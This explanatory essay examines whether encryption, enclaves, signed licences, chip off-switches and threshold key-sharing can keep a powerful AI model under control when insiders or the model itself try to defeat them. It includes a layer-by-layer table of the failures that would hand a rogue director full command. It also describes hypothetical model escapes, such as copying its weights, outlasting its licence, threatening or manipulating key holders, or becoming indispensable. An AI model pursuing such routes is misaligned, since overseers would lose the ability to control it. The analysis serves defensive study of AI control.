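# Whether cryptographic and hardware controls on an AI model can hold when the model can help break them

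## What the controls are and who could turn the model against them

A large AI model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, that are produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, instruct it freely and train away restrictions that its developer built in. Laws, contracts and company rules limit who may do this, but they work only as far as people obey them or fear getting caught. Cryptographers, chip engineers and policy researchers have therefore proposed using encryption and purpose-built hardware to make unauthorized runs fail, whatever the user intends.

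Most of these proposals put the barrier on the chip. The usual reason is that chips are physical objects, and verifiable controls are easier to place on them than on data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Harack, Trager and colleagues give this reason in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements.

Cryptographic and hardware controls come from phones, bank cards and cloud servers, where the thing being protected can't help an attacker. A powerful AI model can read code, search it for flaws and suggest attacks, and many people have legitimate access to some part of the model. Whether the controls still work under those conditions depends first on what they are.

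### From encrypted file to running model

A developer that wants to run its model in someone else's data centre can encrypt the weights and ship only the encrypted files, so that stealing the files alone does little harm. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a design for small devices in which an attacker can easily obtain the encrypted model, so protection depends on the decryption key. The device derives that key from a master key that only code in a protected part of the processor can read. The design also uses authenticated encryption, which lets the device detect any change to the file. Without it, an attacker could flip bits in the encrypted weights, watch how the model's answers change, and perhaps reconstruct a copy from many such observations.

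The protected part is an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor meant to keep data and code secret even from the machine's owner. Irregular, a security firm that wrote a white paper on the subject with the AI developer Anthropic, says those shut out include the operating system and the cloud provider's administrators. Early enclaves had little memory and needed purpose-written software. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the newer form, the confidential virtual machine, which behaves like any rented server but hides its contents from the operator. Graphics processors, on which most large models run, can now join such a machine over an encrypted link. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model with 8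 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The weights are still unencrypted inside the enclave, because the chip has to read them to compute.

Before releasing the decryption key, the developer needs evidence of what will receive it. Attestation provides this evidence through a chip's signed statement of which code it is running. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes the exchange for a private chat service. The client requests statements from the central processor and the graphics chip, and each chip signs with a private key that the manufacturer burnt into it. The evidence includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the software the machine started with. The client compares it with the published fingerprint of the approved version. If even one character of the software has changed, the fingerprints will not match.

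In NVIDIA's guide to such deployments, *Architecture Summary*, a key-release service checks the evidence and sends the model key into the confidential virtual machine only if the evidence passes. The host keeps the service running but cannot read the model. The developer therefore has to trust the chip maker and whoever administers the key-release service, rather than the data centre's staff, with the weights.

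So far the chain fixes where the model runs and in what software, but not who approved the run. To control approval, the proposals add a licence, a signed permission that the chip must receive before it computes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed version. A circuit on the chip generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to an authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence valid for that nonce and returns it. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired into the silicon and, if the signature is valid, adds a fixed amount to a stored usage allowance. The allowance is zero at power-on and drops by one with each operation the circuit permits. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls.

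The chip is designed to stop unless it receives a signed licence, because an owner who wants to keep it running could shield it from an "off" signal but cannot forge a licence.

The authorizer can be a group. In a threshold scheme, any *m* of *n* key holders can act together, but fewer cannot. Petrie recommends such a quorum to guard against theft of the signing key, since a thief with that key could issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch.

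The first half of this chain is already sold commercially, but the second half is mostly still at the proposal stage. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in which 18% of organizations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. The consortium exists to promote the technology, so the adoption figures warrant some skepticism. The finding that 84% of respondents reported difficulties validating attestations, the step on which the release of the key depends, is less flattering and perhaps more informative.

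### The main proposals

Using enclaves to protect weights is the oldest and most modest of the three main ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reports that OpenAI included it in a list of six security measures for AI infrastructure. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached a graphics processor whose identity had been verified. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration, which the institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, built with the start-up Mithril Security. In their system, a "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on his own machines but never sees the weights. The custodian can reliably measure how much computing is done and can stop it. The builders described the system as a proof of concept, too slow on the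 processors they used and open to hardware attacks that still needed countermeasures. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* considers three parties, the model's owner, the data's owner and the provider of the machines, each with secrets to keep from the others. Neither scheme helps much when the model's owner is a group whose members distrust one another.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant for that case among others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. (The casing is called a "secure enclosure". It is a physical object, unlike an enclave.) The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, monitors the data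 and instructions that pass, encrypts what leaves, and can block work that breaks a set of rules. The rules might cap the computation used to train a model, or bind a model's weights to particular devices so that no others can decrypt them. Control over the rules could lie with parties ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

The rules will need revision, and someone could take control through the revision process. The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), requires that the device accept an update if and only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have signed it. Each licence could also specify a minimum software version, so that an owner who ignores an update eventually loses the use of the chip. The first report expresses confidence that some variant is feasible but expects early versions to compromise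 on security. The companion report estimates that flexHEG hardware built into the chips would take roughly four to eight years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace ordinary chips in frontier development.

Petrie's embedded off-switch does less but is meant to be more robust. Thousands of independent security blocks would be spread throughout the chip. Each would run the licence check described above and control some small operation that the chip needs, such as routing data left or right. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

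### What each layer must guarantee

All three proposals depend on the same layers, from mathematics at the bottom to people at the top. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and these proposals have a large one.

The encryption and signature algorithms must make it infeasible to read the weights or forge a licence without the secret key. Cryptographers measure this difficulty as a security level, which is the number of steps the best known attack needs, written as a power of two. A 128-bit level means about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second some ten trillion years. The level falls if someone finds a better attack, even if they keep it secret.

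The protocol, meaning the order and content of the messages, must leave no way to misuse sound algorithms. If a chip accepted the same licence twice, anyone who had recorded one could reuse it, however strong the signature. Each licence is therefore tied to a nonce. Petrie calculates that with 128-bit nonces, a million chips and five years of use, the chance of a new nonce matching one that already has a licence is about 10^-25. The factors he lists multiply to a tenth of the number of licences he states, so the chance is smaller still. Both figures assume that the hardware generates truly random numbers.

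Programmers then have to turn the protocol into code that does only what the protocol specifies. That code includes the licence checker, the key-release service and the attestation software. It also includes the server program that passes a user's question to the model, because that program handles decrypted weights too.

Firmware is the low-level software, below ordinary software, that is built into a device to start and manage it. Petrie and Aarne describe the two mechanisms that protect it. Secure boot lets a device start only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Rollback protection blocks old versions, which may have a valid signature but also a known vulnerability.

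The silicon must execute instructions correctly and keep secret data hidden, even from people who can take physical measurements of it. A side channel is information leaked by timing, power use, memory traffic or other physical traces of a computation. The proposals differ in how exposed they are to side channels. Petrie's security blocks only verify signatures, so they hold only a public key and have no secret to leak. A chip that attests has to sign, so it must contain a private key for as long as it is in service.

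The last group is the key holders, who include directors, regulators, the manufacturer that signs firmware, and the administrators who run the key-release service. They must keep their keys safe and approve only what they mean to approve. Hardware gives them limited help with this. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) observes that hardware mechanisms cover risks at the point of execution but do not by themselves make any institution accountable.

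### Five directors and one model

A company runs a powerful model on machines with all of these controls. Staff and customers use it through ordinary accounts, with limits on what it will do for them. Full command means being able to run the model without those limits, retrain it or set it to any task, and it requires a special licence. Five directors each hold a share of the key that signs these licences, and at least three must take part to sign one. One of the five wants full command alone. She has her key share, an ordinary account and a pass to the machine room.

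Her share is useless by itself. In the standard scheme, published by Adi Shamir in 1979, the key is a number *s*. The dealer who sets up the scheme picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and forms the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx², with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The directors receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points determine such a curve, so any three directors can compute f(0), which is *s*. With two points, exactly one curve fits each possible value of *s*, and with one point, many curves fit each value, the same number for every value. A director with one or two shares therefore knows no more about the key than an outsider does.

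One remaining weakness is that a machine holds the whole key when three directors put it back together. Designers can avoid this with a threshold signature, in which each director computes part of the signature separately and the complete key never exists.

So she has to bypass the scheme, either by getting a governed chip to accept a licence the board never issued or by obtaining the unencrypted weights and running them on chips that have no lock. The table shows what would have to fail at each layer.

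| Layer | What would have to fail | What the director would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The signature or the encryption falls to an attack that needs far fewer steps than its security level promises | Licences at will, or the weights from a copy of the encrypted files |
| Protocol | A chip accepts an old licence again, or a licence for a minor task also opens full command | Use of approvals that the board gave for something else |
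| Code | The licence checker, the key-release service or the program behind her ordinary account contains an exploitable bug | A run without a licence, or a foothold beside the decrypted weights |
| Firmware | A machine starts firmware that she altered, or an outdated signed version | A chip that skips the check |
| Silicon | A chip leaks its attestation key, or survives tampering that disables the check | False attestation, and with it the weights key on a machine under her control |
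| Key holders | Two colleagues lose their shares or sign a request they misunderstand, or an administrator releases the weights key improperly | A valid licence, or the weights themselves |

The attacker usually needs to defeat only one of the controls in the table, because they generally do not protect one another. Perfect encryption, for example, does not guard against a careless administrator. She may need to defeat more than one where the controls overlap. An exploitable bug in the licence checker is little use if the weights key has not yet reached the machine, and on a chip with embedded security blocks she must repeat the attack on most of them.

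Vendors already exclude much of this from what they promise. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* offers protection against a curious host administrator or an attacker who copies files off a disk. It does not cover, among other things, vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine, a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, or physical attack. The director's account sends input to the inference code, her pass admits her to the hardware, and she may well appoint the administrator. The product is meant to keep a cloud provider's staff away from a customer's secrets, so buying it would not by itself protect a company against the director.

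The off-switch proposal has a different gap. Its main objective is to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, because covert training of a dangerous model takes computing on that scale. The director does not need to train anything. She wants one copy of an existing model to work for her, which takes only the chips needed to run that copy. She would still face the thousands of blocks on each chip, but she would not have to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. The defenders are in a worse position if she goes for the weights instead because, as Petrie and Aarne note, stealing data may require compromising only a single device.

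### Two opponents and where they start

The director is an example of a partly authorized party, meaning a person or group entitled to some uses of the model, or holding some of the keys or machines, but not entitled to full command. Such a party starts with legitimate queries to the model, time, a plausible reason to be near the equipment, and colleagues who answer its messages. It has usually lacked expertise. When Petrie and Aarne imagine a state openly breaking a treaty, they picture thousands of technical experts searching the flexHEG logic for flaws, and no director has that many. A model that can do some of the experts' work narrows this gap. It helps less with equipment, because editing a circuit on a modern chip takes specialized machines and practical skill that advice can't replace.

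The company may also log or filter the director's questions, a nuisance a state does not face. She can break them into innocent-looking pieces or use another company's model, but that model will be less useful if the guarded one is well ahead of its competitors.

The second opponent is the model acting on its own. It might try to copy its weights elsewhere, keep running after its licence lapses, or obtain a wider licence. It starts with no key share, no board seat and no way to physically handle the hardware, but it already runs inside the enclave, next to its own decrypted weights, on a chip with a valid licence. Most of an enclave's protections are designed to keep outsiders from looking in and don't address a threat that starts inside. The relevant protection is the constrained input and output channels, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists after attestation and memory encryption.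 These channels prevent data from leaving by accident or malice. How much the model can attempt depends on what its operators connect to them. A model that only returns text to a reader can attempt very little compared with one that can write and run programs on a network.

The off-switch also constrains the model more than the director. When the allowance reaches zero, the model stops, and so does its search for a way out, unless a copy is already running elsewhere. The director can keep planning and try again a month later. In practice the two may work together, since a model can ask a person to do what it cannot do itself, and a person can leave a model to work unattended.

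The proposals' threat models include neither opponent. Petrie designs against a covert project with a billion dollars and, more ambitiously, against a state. Petrie and Aarne consider AI companies, states, outside thieves and rogue employees. Their rogue employee is similar to the director but doesn't have the model's help. The omission is a little odd, because Petrie and colleagues want flexHEGs partly to guard against loss of human control over AI.

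In both cases, the control guards a model that may be the best tool for breaking the control, and the people it guards against can already use part of that model. A rule that three of five directors must agree before anyone takes full command assumes that ordinary use, which needs no such agreement, is safe to allow. If ordinary users can get competent help finding a bug in the licence checker, an account on the model is already a step towards command of it. The hardware cannot easily withhold that help. Petrie and colleagues concede that when someone uses flexHEG devices to look for vulnerabilities in the devices, the hardware cannot determine whether the person means to repair or exploit them. They also expect AI systems to help build the controls by writing the more sophisticated verification software for later generations of the device, with at least as much computing power going to other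 AI systems that scrutinize that software.

Still, a model can help break the controls on it only where there is a flaw to find. It might find a bug in a licence checker, or a faster attack on a signature scheme that is secure only because nobody has thought of one. But no model, however capable, can work out the signing key from the director's single share, because the share contains no information about the key.

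## Four views on whether the controls would hold

A threshold scheme's guarantee does not weaken as the attacker gets cleverer. People who want to confine powerful AI systems have been interested in such guarantees since at least 2010, and the debate since then has been over how much of a working system they can cover. Some expect the mathematics to hold and engineers to fix the rest. Others also trust the mathematics but expect a capable attacker to quickly find weaknesses in everything around it. A third group no longer relies on the mathematics. A fourth thinks a control can work without being unbreakable, if defeating it takes more effort than obeying it or leaves evidence.

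### The cryptographic box of 2010

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Christiano (2010) asked how people could safely run a program far more intelligent than they are and possibly hostile to them. He doubted that cutting its network connection would be enough, because every computer gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those.

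Christiano's answer was fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such schemes exist if a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, is as hard as it looks. A program is also data, so a computer can run an encrypted program without anyone learning what it does. The keepers would encrypt Hal and run it well away from the secret key. Hal's output would also be encrypted. After a fixed time they would destroy Hal, run a simple checking program on the encrypted output, and decrypt a single bit showing whether it passed. They would decrypt more only if it did. In Christiano's main example, they ask Hal for a new AI that a test can certify as friendly, but he noted that any problem with a checkable answer would do.

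The security argument is a reduction, the usual form of proof in cryptography. If Hal could make its machine do something that an observer could detect, the observer could tell a machine running Hal from one running an encrypted harmless program. The encryption makes it infeasible to tell two encrypted inputs apart without the key, so Hal's escape would mean that the scheme itself had failed. Christiano conceded that his proof, his physics or his assumption about lattices might be wrong, but argued that Hal could not create new mistakes by being clever: "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right."

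The replies contain early versions of most of today's arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to the test rather than the box. He thought people were very unlikely to learn how to prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly while still being unable to build a friendly one themselves. Christiano also regarded the test as the weak point. Other readers questioned the encryption. One expected the AI to break it. Another asked whether having been "wrong about lattices" would be much consolation after an escape. A third observed that secure homomorphic encryption would imply P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Confidence in the box should therefore be no higher than confidence in that conjecture.

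Several readers distrusted the software because Christiano's proof covers a scheme on paper, and programmers often introduce bugs when they implement encryption. One reader preferred a plain sandbox that denies access according to a single stored bit, arguing that people can check something so simple. Christiano replied that a provably correct implementation needed verification tools far beyond those of the time, but he strongly suspected that people would have such tools long before human-level AI.

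A later reader raised the problem of side channels, citing Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that became public in 2018. The reader suggested that the AI might signal in a kind of Morse code by alternating between pausing and computing. Christiano answered that a homomorphically encrypted program cannot pause, because the machine performs the same operations whatever the program computes. A leak could still come from the keepers' encryption and decryption, where the secret key is in use. He added that he thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

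His answer does not carry over to an enclave, where what the model computes can affect timing and power use.

Unlike an enclave, the box also makes a program run far more slowly. Christiano guessed at the time that the slowdown would be a couple of billion times, and hoped that researchers could bring it down to around 100. *FHE can't save us* (2024) puts it at between a thousand and a million times. That range may be too low, because the same post says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, a slowdown closer to a billion times. Even the post's very optimistic case, 10 to 100 times, would make the box too expensive for commercial use.

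Other successors have tried to remove the hardness assumption. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) has that aim in its title. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes secure multi-party computation, in which several parties hold shares of the data and compute on them jointly. This method needs no unproven assumption about hard problems, and its proposer claims it is orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption. Its secrecy depends instead on the parties, because if enough of them pool their shares, they can read everything.

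### The mathematics holds and engineers can repair the rest

Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, makes the clearest case for optimism. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk to other cryptographers, Saarinen (2026) concluded that security is improving because "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". A program of fixed length contains a finite number of flaws. Every search reduces that number, whoever carries it out, as long as maintainers fix what turns up and don't add new flaws faster. Attackers with good models may do well for a while, but they will have fewer and fewer flaws to find. Saarinen observes that software patching is at an all-time high. This is consistent with a falling number of flaws, although patching would also be high at first if very many flaws remained.

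Saarinen has also worked with doctoral students at Monash University, using AI models to implement three new signature schemes in which several parties sign together. These are closely related to what the five directors would use. The team implemented each scheme in readable Python that follows the published paper and again in fast Rust code, then checked that both versions produced the same results on the same test inputs. Each scheme took one or two weeks, and he estimates that the work would have taken five times as long without AI. He expects even casual projects to start using formal verification, meaning a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. This used to be too laborious for most of them.

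The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the stronger claim, in their case for provably safe systems, that only unbreakable guardrails will do. They expect advanced AI to be extremely good at manipulating people and breaking into computers. For example, they want guardrails to stop a DNA synthesizer from making whatever sequence an AI on the internet requests. They propose combining mathematical proof with a hardware counterpart, a sort of physical cryptography. An untrusted AI can even supply the proofs, because a small, simple program can check a proof, however hard it was to find. They think only this approach or something equivalent will work.

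The algorithms can be repaired too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, pointed out that the world is replacing its public-key algorithms with ones meant to resist quantum computers. If AI is going to become good at breaking such algorithms, this is the best time for it, since weak candidates can be dropped before anyone relies on them. Hawk, a signature scheme broken in July 2026, was one such candidate. Green stresses in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that it was a proposal and not in use. He adds the condition that AI must not undermine all the hard problems behind these algorithms at once. He also allows that we may live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which ordinary secret-key encryption is possible but public-key encryption is not.

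### The mathematics holds and everything around it leaks

People who hold this view think unbreakable encryption is easier to design than to use without mistakes. The one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key as long as the message, is provably unbreakable if nobody uses a key twice, but people have reused keys and had their messages read. Operators of a control on an AI model can make many more kinds of mistakes, because the control has a large trusted computing base (the hardware and software it relies on for security).

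A pessimist doubts that careful work on each component is enough, because a capable attacker may need only one usable flaw. If a system has 1,000 components, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of containing no usable flaw, the whole system has a 37% chance of containing none. Optimists would rather argue from a figure of about 99.99% per component, which raises the chance for the whole system to 90%.

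Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, add two reasons for expecting such an attacker. AI could generate software that, while already communicating with a target, analyses it and finds zero-days, which are flaws the maintainers don't yet know about. An attacker could also tamper with hardware at any step of a global supply chain, so even if a design is sound, the chip may not match it.

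*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, which also descends from the 2010 box, makes a disputed proposal much like the directors' arrangement. An AI would be trained and run entirely under homomorphic encryption, and readable text could go in or out only when *m* of *n* key holders took part. If the key holders saw bad behaviour, they would destroy enough key shares to make a quorum impossible, and the AI could no longer understand or affect the world.

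Readers answered that cryptography was not the weakest link. A shutdown switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job, and the switch was never the weak part either. One reader listed other ways out for the AI:

- exploiting a flaw in the hardware or software
- threatening *m* of the key holders, or the power company
- persuading a rival firm to steal the source code
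- being so helpful that people hand over control of their own accord

Another reader noted that people can catch misbehaviour only by looking at decrypted output, which gives the AI a chance to manipulate them. The proposer agreed that humans are the weakest part of the scheme but defended it as a marginal improvement, mainly because a thief could not use the weights without the key.

If this view is right, a clean record is poor evidence that a control works, because there may be flaws that nobody capable of finding them has looked for yet.

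### The mathematics itself may fail

On 30 July 2026 the cryptographer Cong Ling wrote to a forum run by NIST, the American standards agency, where specialists discuss its choice of quantum-resistant algorithms. In the message, which Saarinen reproduced in his talk, Ling said that AI had beaten humans at cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes, and called this a historic moment. He could imagine a crisis in which, at worst, "all human-designed cryptosystems are broken by AI". Whether or not that happened, he thought an era of "Post-AI Cryptography" had begun.

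In June, Ling and three colleagues published a proposed fast attack on Hawk, but other researchers, with help from AI, soon found that one of the attack's assumptions was false. Anthropic then announced its own AI-assisted attack on Hawk, and Hawk's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Ling concluded that humans make mistakes and are slower than AI. Saarinen, one of the researchers who found the false assumption, was much more cheerful about the summer's events.

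This view also draws support from the fact that cryptographic hardness, the impossibility of solving some mathematical problem with any feasible amount of computation, is mostly assumed. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that public-key encryption relies on certain operations being easier to do than to undo, which nobody has proved. A large quantum computer would break most public-key encryption now in use, and the replacements may prove insecure too. Christiano had conceded in 2010 that nobody knew his lattice problem was hard, only that nobody had managed to solve it.

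The evidence for hardness is therefore largely that humans have failed to find a solution, which is weaker evidence about what a different kind of mathematician might do. Even estimates of what human mathematicians can do have sometimes been wrong. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, estimated that breaking a 129-digit RSA key would take quadrillions of years. Others broke it in 1994. Designers are even worse at judging their own work. *AI safety mindset* quotes a programmer who, as a student in the early 1970s, devised a cipher that he thought no intelligence agency could crack. He later found the same cipher in introductory textbooks, where cracking it was a homework exercise.

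A failure at this level would also be harder to contain than a bug. An attack on the signature scheme would work on every chip with the licence-checking key wired into the silicon, and no software update could change the circuit. Anyone who had copied the encrypted weights years before could decrypt them after the encryption failed.

### Controls need only be costly or revealing to defeat

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) argues that controls should be judged by who is attacking and what the attack costs them, rather than by whether the hardware is "tamper-proof". Ansari distinguishes commercial firms avoiding fees or reporting rules, well-funded groups operating in permissive countries, and states with specialized semiconductor laboratories. Firms will mostly look for weak firmware and faulty licence checks, which existing techniques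 can in principle address. Well-funded groups can also buy tools that read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its voltage at the critical moment. For these first two kinds of attacker, a control succeeds if getting around it costs more than complying.

A state can open a chip and edit its circuits, and no plausible price will deter it. But each chip must be edited separately, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. Ansari regards a backdoor inserted at the factory as the more serious threat from states, because it would spread across a whole production run. Against states, the controls aim to provide evidence of tampering. They follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from misusing its own nuclear material but can make misuse likely to be detected. For chips, the evidence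 might come from inspections, from cutting sample chips open, or from a register that no longer matches the machines.

Ansari's paper rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. It rates cryptographic control by several parties, which is what the directors would want, as speculative. Ansari argues that imperfect protection can still govern behaviour. The defence of the kill switch as a marginal improvement relies on the same reasoning.

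This view requires the least of engineers and the most of institutions. A broken seal deters only if somebody inspects it and can respond in time. Inspectors have time to respond to a state that secretly trains a model over many months, but not to a director who copies the weights in one night.

### Where the views part

**Whether hard problems stay hard.** Ling's worst case would undo every control that relies on computational hardness, but not all cryptography relies on it. The secret sharing that divides the directors' key would survive any advance in mathematics, and so would some forms of multi-party computation. Designers need to know how much of a control they can build from such methods, and how confident they can be in the rest. AI could also help them. Saarinen expects it to prove some security claims that humans have failed to prove, though he warns that humans may be unable to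 understand some of the proofs.

The views differ on whether code can be free of usable flaws. Saarinen's argument holds only if code stops changing, or at least changes slowly enough for people to remove flaws faster than new ones appear. The pessimists expect new features and connections to keep adding flaws. They can also point out that a proof covers only what is in its specification. As one reader of Christiano's post put it, "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." Both sides need to know whether a small, stable core, such as a licence checker, can be made free of usable flaws, even though a whole data centre never will be.

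**Whether chips can be made sound.** A proof that a chip's design is correct does not establish that the factory built that design, or what information the finished chip leaks through its power use. Engineers also cannot patch silicon the way they patch software. Tegmark and Omohundro need hardware that reliably enforces what the proofs establish, while Ansari needs much less from the hardware. This is where the optimists seem to depend most on technology that does not yet exist.

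**Who searches first.** A finite stock of flaws helps defenders only if they find the dangerous ones first and close the patch window, the time between discovering a flaw and repairing it on the machines in use. AI makes searching easier for both sides. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik, who holds no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, describes getting results by using AI to generate and test attack ideas on lattice cryptography and discarding most of them. In his experience, ideas are now easy to generate, and getting rid of the bad ones is the hard part. More people can therefore join the search, and some of them will be attackers. The order of access matters a great deal for a company guarding its newest model, because its own directors and staff may be able to use the model before the firms that make its chips and key-release software can.

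Cheap expertise also makes Ansari's prices less reliable, because a control priced on the assumption that a firm works alone may be too weak if a model helps the firm.

**Whether design can compensate.** Even if every layer of protection can fail, an attacker may have to defeat several. A reader of Christiano's post argued that if two independently written checking programs each have a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, an AI can fool both only 25% of the time. Another reader replied that nobody could know that the two chances were independent, and that a superintelligence able to find one flaw might well find the other. Designers can also restrict how the AI communicates. Christiano's sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter, which its owner can set to alter messages in any way. Narrow channels and extra layers make a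 model less useful, and homomorphic encryption makes it hardly usable. *FHE can't save us* argues that no company under competitive pressure would accept even a tenfold increase in cost, so designers may need much cheaper protections.

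## What mathematics guarantees and what it only assumes

Cryptographic controls on an AI model rely on three kinds of mathematical protection. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, or a single share of a divided secret, reveals nothing an attacker could use to recover the original. Other ciphers and hash functions do reveal usable information, and they are secure only if nobody finds a method much faster than trying every possibility. Public-key schemes, which include most of the signatures on licences and attestations, need a problem that is easy for whoever holds a secret and hard for everyone else. Only the first kind has been proved secure, and the case for the other two rests on good arguments and a long record of failed attacks.

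### Secrets that no intelligence can recover

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the mathematician Claude Shannon considered an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He called secrecy perfect if intercepting a message does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible content. Suppose a board will send either "yes" or "no". It tosses a coin beforehand and tells only the recipient the result. On heads, 0 means yes and 1 means no, and on tails the meanings are reversed. Someone who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about the answer, because "yes" and "no" were equally likely to produce it. A one-time pad repeats this for each bit of a longer message, with a fresh toss each time.

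Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a one-time pad would be a random file of 140 gigabytes, guarded as carefully as the weights. Shannon thought perfect systems suited the highest levels of command, or cases with few possible messages. A one-time pad also doesn't prevent tampering. If a board sends a yes-or-no answer as one encrypted bit, anyone who can flip that bit in transit reverses the answer without knowing what it was.

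Secret sharing is more practical. The five directors' scheme, in which any three can recover the signing key, works the same way with tiny numbers. Let all arithmetic be modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The secret is 7, and the dealer picks the curve f(x) = 7 + 6x + 2x². The five shares, f(1) to f(5), are 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9. For any curve of this form,

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3),

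so the first three directors can compute 6 − 3 + 4 = 7.

Now suppose our director holds the second share and has bribed the holder of the first. She can fill in two of the three terms and gets f(0) = 3 + f(3). The secret is three more than a number she doesn't have. Whatever secret she guesses, one curve fits both her shares:

| Guess at the secret | Curve that fits her two shares | Third share on that curve |
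|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x + 5x² | 10 |
| 1 | 1 + 2x + 12x² | 11 |
| 3 | 3 + 12x | 0 |
| 7 (correct) | 7 + 6x + 2x² | 4 |
| 12 | 12 + 5x + 11x² | 9 |

The other eight guesses work equally well. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* proves that this holds for any prime and any threshold, and that all the candidates are equally likely. A superintelligence with her two shares would still have to choose among the same thirteen numbers.

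The proof requires the dealer to choose the coefficients uniformly at random. The guess of 3 in the table corresponds to a straight line, with no x² term. If a programmer had excluded zero as the x² coefficient to guarantee a curve, the director could rule out 3. With a realistic prime this leak would be negligible, but a poor random number generator could reveal much more.

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve with the same f(0). A share stolen before the replacement is no use with one stolen after it.

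But the director could start from the public key instead of the shares. Every governed chip contains this key for checking licences, and it determines the signing key. With unlimited computation, she could try signing keys until one matched. No signature that anyone can check with a public key is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The encrypted weights have the same weakness. Shannon calculated that a message much longer than its key usually has only one sensible decryption. For a simple substitution cipher, about 50 letters are enough. A file of encrypted weights is billions of times longer than its key, so the file almost certainly determines the key, and the only protection is the amount of computation needed to find it. The company could avoid this by using Shamir's scheme to divide the weights themselves among the directors. Each share need be no larger than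 the weights, so each director would keep a 140-gigabyte file. Three directors would still have to reassemble the model somewhere before running it.

### What it costs to try every key

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The most common one is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. If nobody knows a shortcut, an attacker has to try keys until one works.

A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A machine that would need ten trillion years to try them all would find the right one after about five trillion years on average. Adding machines shortens the search, but not enough to make it practical. In a rough estimate on a cryptography mailing list, Goucher calculated that a planet covered in solar panels, all powering ideally efficient code-testing hardware, could run 10^30 trials a second. At that rate, 2^128 trials would take 11 years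 and 2^256 would take around 4 × 10^39 years. By the figure he cites, real hardware is about a thousand times less efficient.

Physics also sets a minimum energy for a brute-force search. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A counter that runs through 2^128 values overwrites at least one bit at every step, so counting that far takes nearly 10^18 joules, about 0.2% of the energy the world produces in a year. The blogger fspreen (2016) did the same calculation and concluded that a sufficiently determined organization could break a 128-bit key by brute force.

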